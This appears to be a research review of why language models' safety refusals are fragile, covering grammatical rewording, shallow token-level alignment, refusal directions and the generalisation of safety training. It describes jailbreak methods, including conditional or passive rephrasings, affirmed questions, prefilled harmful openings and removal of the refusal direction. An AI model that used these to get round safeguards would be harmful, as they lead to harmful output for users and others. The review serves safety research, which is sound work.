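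A guard model scored the replies and agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 examples. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labelled a reply a refusal when the human labelled it compliant, so the true failure rates may be somewhat higher.

These results fit poorly with the experiment on 370 harmful requests, in which indirect or hypothetical questions made three models safer and barely affected the other two. That experiment used commercial models, a single reply and different rewordings, any of which could explain the disagreement. The weakness may mainly affect open models, or may show up clearly only over repeated tries.

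Grammar also affected false refusals. In the single-reply test, Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands and 98 of 100 harmful statements, but it also refused 25 harmless commands and 30 harmless statements. With passive questions, it refused 90 harmful requests and only 8 harmless ones. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (the signal-detection measure d′) was about 2.6 for statements and 2.7 for passive questions, so switching from statements to passive questions only made it more permissive. For conditionals, d′ was about 2.1, which suggests that they also made the model somewhat worse at telling the two apart. These estimates are rough, based on 100 prompts of each kind.

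Grammar alone doesn't easily explain why the model refused harmful statements almost as often as harmful commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest, in discussing a later experiment, that commands and statements may both express harmful intent more explicitly. If so, the sentence forms differ partly in meaning. "I would like to know" states what the user wants, while "if someone wanted to" leaves open whether the user wants it.

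### Whether the model still detects harm

A model might answer a conditional request because it has failed to notice the harm, or because it has noticed and still not refused. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity:

1. They recorded the activity at every layer for each prompt and averaged it over the prompt's tokens.
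2. For each layer, they calculated the average activity for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, using 70% of the commands.
3. They classified each new prompt by whether its activity was closer to the harmful average or the harmless one, taking all the layers together.

Klerings and colleagues trained the probe only on commands, then tested it on the remaining 30% of the prompts in all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed near 70% for each form. They conclude that the models still represent harm when the grammar changes, so something else must be preventing refusal.

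The conclusion is plausible, but 70% accuracy is not very high when guessing would score 50%. Gemma 2 2B's own replies to commands separated harmful requests from harmless ones 87.5% of the time, so the model must use information that this kind of probe misses. A change of grammar could weaken that information without changing the probe's accuracy. The test does rule out a complete failure to detect harm in unfamiliar sentence forms.

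### A feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues then looked for the missing cause inside Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an automatically generated label describing the text that activates it.

The researchers first took conditional requests that the model had answered and calculated which early features, if strengthened, would most increase an internal refusal signal. They then kept the features whose activity differed between commands and conditionals in unrelated text. Finally, they read the features' labels and chose those that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing. The most effective feature had a label about imperative verbs and expressions related to commands.

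Strengthening this feature restored refusal in all 97 cases where the model had answered a harmful request that was not phrased as a command. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount did so in about 18% of cases. Strengthening similar features in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B restored refusal in 97% and 98% of cases, respectively.

Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma stopped refusing 23% of harmful commands and gave harmful content in reply to only 8%. Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal depends on harmful meaning combined with a command-like form, and that a strong enough sign of harm can keep the model refusing even without that form.

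The comparison with random features overstates how special the command feature is, because the researchers chose it for raising the refusal signal and tuned its strength to raise that signal as far as possible. A stricter control would use features that raise the signal equally but have nothing to do with grammar. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about 55% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts it had previously answered, which means that much of the effect was a general increase in refusals.

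It is also unclear whether the feature represents grammar alone. Several other features that restored refusal had labels about "how to" phrases or requests for information. These may track whether the user is asking for instructions, which is part of a request's meaning and a sensible thing for refusal to depend on. The experiment shows that such features can trigger refusal, but not how much of the difference in refusal between grammatical forms they normally cause.

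### Commands in the training data

If models associate refusal with commands, their training data may be the reason. Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each English prompt in the post-training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. Commands made up 59–87% of these sentences, depending on the model and training stage, and questions made up the rest. 96–97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

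People phrase requests to chatbots differently from the training data. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Commands made up 34.1% of the requests from 2023 and 28.0% of those from 2025. Counting only commands and questions, as Klerings and colleagues did, commands made up about 45% in both years. People may share unusual conversations more readily than routine ones, but the difference from the training data is large.

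Šekrst and Karlić also found that the combined share of requests made up of sentence fragments or pasted text with no instruction rose from about 8% to 17%. Most of the eight forms are full sentences, so the set leaves out some increasingly common ways of asking.

The link between the training data and refusal is less direct than it appears from these figures. Klerings and colleagues report that the safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both models still failed more often on some sentence forms than on others. They argue that the imbalance in the other data was strong enough to cause this. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the differences between models, since Apertus had the lowest share of commands in its first training stage (59%), but one Apertus model had the largest gap in refusal. This comparison is weak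 evidence because the models differ in many other ways, and an experiment that changes only the data is more informative.

### Retraining with varied grammar

Klerings and colleagues ran such an experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one copy on instruction data with no safety examples, one with safety examples written as commands, and one with safety examples in varied grammatical forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the last two copies. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful reply in ten tries.

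| Form of request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Varying the grammar of the safety examples cut failures on conditional requests from 85% to 8%, but it raised failures on commands from 0% to 23%, making the most familiar form the least safe. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because fewer of the safety examples were commands, while most of the ordinary training prompts were still commands that the model was supposed to follow. Averaged over the eight forms, the failure rate still fell from 41% to about 12%.

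The two models had similar task scores. The model trained on safety examples with varied grammar scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU and 2.7 points higher on GSM8K than the model trained on safety examples written as commands. Their scores for following instructions and for common sense were within about a point of each other. The results do not include rates of false refusal, which rose sharply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion added more refusals to their training data.

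This is good evidence that the grammar of safety examples affects which requests a model refuses, but it doesn't show that biased safety examples created the whole problem. With no safety examples, the model already failed on 90% of conditional requests and 38% of commands, a gap of 52 points. Some of that difference must come from pretraining, the ordinary instruction data or the requests themselves. A question about how something is done may be easier to answer harmfully than a command to produce a particular document.

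Refusal learned from commands carried over to some other forms. It reduced failures by 31 points on present questions and 36 points on future ones, but by only 5 on conditionals. The model had therefore learned more than to refuse harmful commands, but it was still far from recognising the same request in every form.

Klerings and colleagues also tested two existing defences, neither designed with grammar in mind. One, meant to remedy shallow alignment, trains a model to return to refusing after the start of a harmful reply. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points. The other, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it detects harm, worked well on commands. In the other forms, the models mostly gave ordinary refusals instead, and they also refused more harmless requests.

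### Task accuracy under changes of grammar

None of the experiments in *Mood Matters* measured task accuracy in different grammatical forms. The retrained models answered MMLU and GSM8K questions only in their standard wording. Their scores stayed level, which shows that varied safety training did little harm to capability, but leaves open whether capability is steady when the grammar changes. On its own, the study shows that refusal is sensitive to grammatical form, but not that it is more sensitive than capability.

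In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) measured accuracy separately. They gave five models classification and question-answering tasks with the instruction phrased as a question, a command or a statement. Accuracy was usually lower with statements, and neither questions nor commands were consistently better than the other. Some differences were large. OPT-IML 1.3B classified about 92–93% of film reviews correctly when the instruction was a question or a command, but only 64% when it was a statement.

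Those models are old and mostly weak by current standards, and newer ones seem less sensitive to phrasing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found that phrasing the instruction as a question instead of a command lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 3.6 points on average, while phrasing it as a statement raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed the structure of test questions, for instance from active to passive, while trying to keep the same words. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 1.6 points across 23 models, and by between 1.6 and 2.4 points for the four models that also appear in *Mood Matters*. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, but some substitutions damaged the questions, such as one that turned Maslow's "hierarchy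 of needs" into a "ladder of necessities".

The drop of about 2 points in accuracy and the rise of 15–71 points in unsafe compliance come from quite different measures. Kostić and colleagues report the average effect of a mixture of changes, with one answer per question, while Klerings and colleagues report the worst form over ten tries. Accuracy can look just as fragile when a single failure across many rewordings counts against the model. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.6% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 18.8% in the original and every rewording. Counting a failure on any version therefore raised its failure rate by 64 points.

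That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because 20 rewordings provide more ways to fail than ten tries at one wording. The rewordings also changed much more than grammar. Some added ambiguity or removed content, although a language model checked that the answer stayed the same.

The single-reply results for Gemma 2 2B are more comparable with those of Kostić and colleagues. Unsafe compliance barely changed when a harmful request went from an active question (11%) to a passive one (10%), but it rose from 0% to 24% when a command became a conditional. Whether the sentence directly asks the model for something therefore seems to matter more than grammar in general, and Kostić and colleagues did not test the effect of changing that.

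### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models use sentence structure as a shortcut to an answer. They define a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions in the training data usually follow one pattern, a model may learn to give a geographical answer to any prompt with that pattern, even when the prompt is about something else.

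To separate pattern from meaning, they wrote five versions of each prompt, which they illustrate with a question about Paris whose answer is "France". The last two columns show how often OLMo 2 7B gave the expected answer in their main experiment, first when prompts used the pattern it had learned for the subject and then when they used a pattern from another subject.

| Version | Paris example | Same subject's pattern | Another subject's pattern |
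|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Where is Paris located?" | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same pattern | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 75% | 63% |

Comparing the versions reveals the shortcut. A model that follows meaning should do well on the exact wording, the synonyms and the paraphrase, but should not give the usual answer when the words are opposites or nonsense. A model that has memorised a link between Paris and France should say "France" every time. High scores with antonyms, but much lower scores when the sentence pattern comes from another subject, suggest that the model relies on the pattern.

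Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, had its own sentence pattern. When the pattern came from another subject, accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Accuracy on paraphrases fell less, by 9 to 34 points, partly because it was lower to begin with.

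The researchers deliberately used neutral wording, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that it would not reveal the topic. But the wording also didn't tell the model which fact to give. France, a river or a famous resident could all complete a sentence about what a town is associated with, and only the sentence pattern indicated which answer the researchers wanted. In one of their examples, "England" counts as a wrong answer for a sentence about the United Kingdom because the expected answer was "London". The result shows that models readily learn sentence patterns as cues, but it exaggerates how much a pattern would matter when the words make the question clear.

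Shaib and colleagues therefore also used standard instruction tasks to test models without this special training. When the models judged the sentiment of posts, GPT-4o's accuracy on the synonym versions fell from 69% with one group of patterns to 36% with the other, and OLMo 2 7B's fell from 85% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not change.

These tests are less specific than the main experiment. Shaib and colleagues treated a pattern as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it had not. Any sensitivity to prompts would therefore produce some fall in accuracy, whether or not the model had linked patterns to subjects. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these tasks, and they did not test reasoning models. Using borrowed patterns with harmful requests often reduced refusal in OLMo 2 7B, so the effect extended beyond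 factual answers.

### A shared shortcut

Refusing and answering can both depend on the same kind of shortcut. A model learns that a certain sentence structure usually goes with a certain response, and the structure then influences the response even when the meaning calls for a different one. Sensitivity to grammar is therefore not unique to safety training, but whether it affects refusal more than accuracy remains an open question.

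For current models, the evidence leans towards refusal being more sensitive to sentence structure than accuracy is. Rephrasing a command as a conditional raised unsafe compliance by 24 points in a single-reply test, while changes of grammar typically lowered recent models' accuracy by 2–4 points. Different starting levels cannot explain so large a gap. But the refusal figure comes from one small model and a change that may also soften the request, while the accuracy figures come from other models and other changes.

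Klerings and colleagues have put harmful and harmless requests into the eight forms. Giving the same models mathematics problems in those forms, with the same number of tries, would show directly whether refusal or mathematical performance changes more.

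## What "shallow" safety training means, and the evidence from inside models

Researchers often explain fragile refusal by calling safety training "shallow". This can mean that training changes only the first few tokens of a reply, covers only a narrow range of inputs, or makes refusal depend on a few internal features. There is good evidence that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. But this doesn't explain why changing a request's grammar can turn a refusal into an answer, because training a model to refuse even partway through a reply left most of its sensitivity to grammar in place.

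### Three separate claims

| Meaning of "shallow" | What it claims | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Safety training changes only the first few tokens of a reply | Compare the trained model with its base version at each position |
| Input coverage | The model refuses only requests that resemble its safety examples | Reword, reformat or translate the requests |
| Internal concentration | Refusal depends on a few features or parts of the model | Alter those parts and see whether refusal disappears or returns |

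A model could refuse harmful requests in every grammatical form and language, but only because training had made its replies open with an apology. Its safety training would cover many kinds of input but lack token depth. Another model could recover from a harmful opening at any point in its reply, but only when the request was phrased as a command. A single internal signal could also control refusal even if the model computed that signal from a thorough analysis of the request.

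### The first tokens of a reply

The standard evidence on token depth comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then measured how differently a safety-trained model and its base version predicted each token of those answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at position k:

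D(k) = Σ π_aligned(v | x, y<k) × log [π_aligned(v | x, y<k) / π_base(v | x, y<k)]

Here x is the request, y<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum covers every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the trained model gave one token a 90% chance and another 10%, and the base model did the reverse, the divergence would be about 1.8.

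In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

Training can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero just by making the first token unlikely, while the rest remains as likely as before once the answer has started.

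Qi and colleagues showed that base models can already continue a refusal once it has been started. With no refusal phrase to start the reply, the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of harmful requests. When the researchers started the reply with a refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase. Safety training therefore only has to teach a model to start a refusal, because the model learns how to continue one in pretraining.

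Conversely, the chat version of Llama 2 gave no harmful answers under normal conditions, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied the first 40, the rate was 57.0%.

### Training that reaches further into the reply

To extend the effect, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests with matching refusals. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1–100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model practised stopping partway through. They also trained it to reproduce its original replies to harmless instructions. This raised the divergence well beyond the opening tokens and reduced harmful replies in several tests:

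| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, main test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, main test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training worked best when the experiment changed the reply. It helped less when the experiment changed the request, but still cut failures by at least half.

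Preference training can also affect tokens beyond the first few. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with standard preference training. Averaged over three models, suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20–100 was 9.0 with the curriculum and 3.3 with standard training.

Protecting the opening of a reply also matters during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they penalised large changes to the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. A similar constraint also worked in Xiao and colleagues' style experiments.

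### Why the change is concentrated at the start

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive shallow alignment from the way language models learn. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. The argument has five steps:

1. Once a reply is under way, the base model can predict the next token well, whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer. In the idealised version, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.
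2. A nearly certain prediction is hard to change. A token's probability p changes with the model's score for that token at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. After t_c, the sum of the squares of all such rates is below 2ε.
3. Training changes the model's parameters, which in turn change the scores. If the scores respond to the parameters at a rate of at most C, the later probabilities respond at a rate below C√(2ε).
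4. The training signal adds up contributions from every position. The later ones are small, so the update mostly changes the early tokens. This applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training.
5. The update leaves the later predictions nearly certain, so the same argument applies to the next update. With small enough steps, the finished model's later predictions stay close to those of the base model.

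The derivation describes a real tendency, but the models were much less certain than it assumes. Lyu, Cai and colleagues measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. They present this as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

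An average probability of 0.5 is too low for the argument to explain a steep drop by itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When p averages 0.5, the average gradient is half its maximum, so the gradient on the opening tokens could be at most about twice that average.

Other causes probably contribute. Bach and colleagues argue that a token's position matters, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a stronger training signal. Qi and colleagues point to the training examples, since people don't naturally write replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal is also hardly ever penalised for what it would have said after a different opening. The success of recovery training supports this explanation, since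 256 suitable examples and an ordinary fine-tuning objective were enough to change the later tokens.

### Safety training that uses reasoning

Newer methods train a model to reason about safety before it answers, which moves the change away from the opening words. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model assesses the user's intent, states a decision to comply or refuse, and then writes its reply. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same instructions. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

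For Llama 3.1 8B, one version of this training raised the average rate of safe replies in multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. The average score on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

The final reply still depended on a short stretch of text. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be a refusal, even the model without the extra training always gave a safe reply. They describe their method as using shallowness rather than removing it.

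*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded safe reasoning as well as safe answers. On a test that scores the two separately, its 7-billion-parameter model reached 99% for answers and 78% for reasoning. When trained instead with a single reward for a safe response, the same model also reached 99% for answers, but only 27% for reasoning, compared with 25% before training. These scores don't measure token depth, but recovery training and the divergence that Ma and colleagues measured both suggest that shallow alignment is a common but avoidable result of standard training.

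### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for internal concentration is the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that differs between prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the calculation for each layer ℓ:

r(ℓ) = average of h(ℓ, x) over refused prompts − average of h(ℓ, x) over prompts not refused

Here h(ℓ, x) is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at layer ℓ for prompt x. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, and a prompt's position along that direction indicates how strongly the model tends to refuse.

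Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether this direction controls refusal or merely accompanies it. The chat models normally refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's harmful requests. Removing the direction from their internal activity made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

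Later work found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear, and found a different direction for each. Strengthening any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The paper's explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and each kind also has features of its own.

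Refusal also seems to depend more on some of a model's parameters than on others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers. In all six searches that added feed-forward layers in blocks of four, layers 8–11 were the best block to copy first.

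These results suggest that refusal is somewhat concentrated within the model, but not that it sits in a single small module. Copying five consecutive whole layers restored few refusals or none in most tests, and adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusal. The main tests used at most 30 harmful prompts each, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model did not. A larger check with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts used the same selection method.

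Even if a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal, that would not show that refusal depends on superficial cues, because many kinds of information about a request could affect the signal along that direction. Tests of what raises or lowers the signal are more informative about sensitivity to wording. Simple internal signals are also not unique to safety. Fu and colleagues used a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

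### Detecting harm without refusing

According to *Minionese* (2026), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two internal directions, one representing harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another representing refusal at the tokens that follow it. Changing one direction had different effects from changing the other, and the harmfulness signal could survive jailbreaks that suppressed refusal.

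This fits the grammar experiments, in which a harm probe worked about equally well on every sentence form while refusal varied. It also fits the finding that models could often state the intent of a harmful request and still answer it.

The harmfulness signal can even become clearer as a harmful answer continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through replies and read the model's internal activity there. The later the insertion, the more easily a simple classifier could separate harmful replies from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. A model whose safety training lacks token depth may therefore still represent the harm well into a reply, though it doesn't necessarily use the signal that the classifier reads.

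### Alarming words and harmful requests

If safety training taught models only to react to alarming words, they should answer harmful requests that lack them. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with four groups of 120 prompts. Kwon fixed the list of trigger words before looking at the results.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% |
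| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding | 59% |
| Harmless and ordinary | 8% |

The model refused harmful requests that contained none of the listed words, and it answered 41% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. This is good evidence against the crudest form of keyword matching.

But the two harmful groups were both at 100%, so the test could not reveal a small effect of trigger words. Under the margin model, the words could have raised the refusal signal in requests that were already far past the threshold. The two groups also contained different AdvBench requests, rather than the same requests with words removed, and those without the listed words may have contained other telling words.

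Kwon therefore repeated the comparison on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. If the groups were the same size as before, the margin of error on that 7-point difference would be about 12 points, so the effect could be zero or fairly large. SmolLM2 refused only 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

The gap between 59% and 8% among harmless prompts probably overstates the effect of alarming words. All the alarming-sounding prompts came from XSTest and all the ordinary ones came from a general instruction set, so the groups differed in more than their vocabulary. Both models are also very small by current standards.

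Kwon's results are compatible with the word-replacement experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Kwon used a fixed list of words, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose the word that mattered most to each model's refusal signal. A model can respond to the harmful meaning of a request and still give some words too much weight.

The same is true of grammar. The command form can make refusal of a harmful request more likely, but it doesn't trigger refusal by itself. In a control experiment, Klerings and colleagues gave three models 60 harmless everyday commands, and the models refused at most 1% of them. The models refused 90–99% of harmful commands.

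### A question followed by an affirmation

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested whether refusal depends on the meaning of the whole message. They compared a direct statement, the same words as a question, and the question followed by an affirmation. A harmless example is "Bleach is safe on a wool carpet", "Bleach is safe on a wool carpet?" and "Bleach is safe on a wool carpet? Yes." A model may have good reason to treat the question differently, because it leaves the matter open, but the affirmation commits the speaker to the claim again.

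In 108 matched sets of harmful propositions, Qwen3.5-VL 27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with an affirmation. Adding the affirmation recovered only about half of the refusals lost when the statements were rephrased as questions.

The refusal direction showed a similar pattern. Turning a statement into a question weakened the refusal signal in 99 of 105 examples, and adding the affirmation restored 63% of the average loss. Xu and colleagues studied 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but not the question or the affirmed question. In all 13, its output for the affirmed question endorsed the original proposition. Adding the remaining internal difference between the statement and the affirmed question restored refusal in 12 cases.

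To find which part of the difference mattered, they isolated the part that matched the original shift from statement to question. Adding this part alone restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, while random changes of the same size restored it in none. After they removed the part's overlap with the refusal direction, adding it restored refusal in only one case. The question form thus seems to have left a trace that still weakened refusal after the affirmation restored the meaning.

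The same pattern appeared in some commercial image generators. The researchers asked them to draw signs bearing the text, with a check mark as the affirmation. On 100 randomly chosen prompts from one collection, gpt-image-2 returned an image for 78% of the statements and 91% of the affirmed questions. The gap grew from 13 points to 27 in a larger set of prompts, but these were chosen because gpt-image-2 had blocked the statement, which favours a large gap. On statements from a hate-speech test, Ideogram 4.5 returned an image for 53% of the statements and 81% of the affirmed questions. Seedream 5.0 Pro blocked almost nothing on the same test, returning images for 97% and 98%.

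These generators may use separate filters, so we can't tell from their results why a request failed. The internal evidence comes from one model and a few selected cases. That model also refused fewer than a third of the direct statements, so many of the propositions were probably close to its threshold for refusal. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence that surface form can affect refusal even when the finished message has the same meaning.

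### From brittleness to shallowness

Refusals that change with wording are reasonable evidence that a model's safety training is shallow in input coverage, but not that it is shallow in token depth. Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed left about three-quarters of Gemma 2 9B's grammar gap in place. Klerings and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to grammar and shallow alignment are different problems that need separate solutions.

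Their retrained model supports the same conclusion, because varying the grammar of its safety examples made it far safer on conditional requests even though the training didn't try to change later parts of the reply. Nobody measured that model's token depth, though, so the training might have changed that too. A single test on Gemma also doesn't rule out that stronger recovery training would do more.

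The two properties can still interact. The wording of a request affects whether the reply opens with a refusal. If the reply opens harmfully instead, token depth affects whether the model can recover. Optimised text added to a request is usually designed to produce a compliant opening, which may be why recovery training partly protected Llama 2 against it.

Token depth also poorly explains a difference between safety and capability, because post-training seems to change the start of a reply most for harmless instructions too, though the effect is stronger for harmful requests. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that a base model favoured more than its trained version did. For harmful requests, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 later on. For harmless instructions, it fell from 30 to 25.

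## Why safety might generalise less well, and what changes in training do

Better training methods often halve a model's safety failures on unfamiliar prompts, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from how developers teach safety. But a theory from 2026 gives a reason to expect some fragility under any training, because the safe way to do a task may depend more sharply on the task's details than the careless way does.

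### Two explanations

In their account of jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety behaviours generalise badly because safety examples are fewer and less varied than other training data. If this coverage explanation is right, adding the missing kinds of prompt should close the gap, while adding more prompts of kinds already covered should do little. A skill learned from equally narrow data should also be just as fragile.

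The other explanation is that safety is intrinsically harder to carry over to new cases because it depends on more details. What the user has already tried hardly affects how to clean a carpet, but it can affect whether the advice is safe. If the user has already applied bleach, for example, an ammonia cleaner could produce poisonous gas. If safe behaviour generally depends on more details, safety should still generalise less well than ordinary skills when a model is trained on equally many and equally varied examples of both.

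### The Lipschitz argument

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* formulates intrinsic difficulty mathematically for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as producing text. An agent learns by imitating a teacher on some tasks and then has to perform new ones.

The argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input:

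Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

Here f takes a description of a task and gives the best action. If the constant is 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the best action by at most 0.2. With a higher constant, a learner can infer less about a new task from similar ones it has seen.

The proof covers linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem. The state of a system, x, responds to the controller's action u and to outside disturbances w, and each step has a cost:

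next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrix Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters and serves as the description of the task. An unsafe controller minimises the average penalty under random disturbances, while a safe one minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

A heater that keeps a room near a target temperature shows why safety raises the constant. Let x be the room's deviation from the target, and suppose a fifth of it remains at the next step, so that next x = 0.2x + u + w. The cost is qx² + u², where q, between 0 and 1, sets how much comfort matters compared with energy. The best controller has the form u = −kx, and its strength k depends on q:

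| Importance of comfort, q | Unsafe controller, k | Safe controller, k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.200 |

The worst disturbance is a long draught from one side, which keeps adding to the deviation, so the safe controller has to react strongly even when q is small. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.25, compared with 0.21 for the unsafe one. If a learner knew only the values at q = 0 and q = 1 and drew a straight line between them, its error at q = 0.1 would be about 0.009 for the unsafe controller and 0.105 for the safe one.

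The general theorem is weaker than this example:

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(unsafe)

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices line up. For the heater, α is 1 and the whole factor is 0.83, which is below 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the safe controller has the higher constant, although the safe controller's constant is six times as high. The factor can be arbitrarily large for other systems, particularly those in which deviations die away quickly. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the factor was below 1 or the theorem's assumptions did not hold.

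### Safe and unsafe teachers

The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows each agent's error, which is how far its actions differed from its teacher's. Errors can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
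| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoiding banned areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, withstanding disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records, language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

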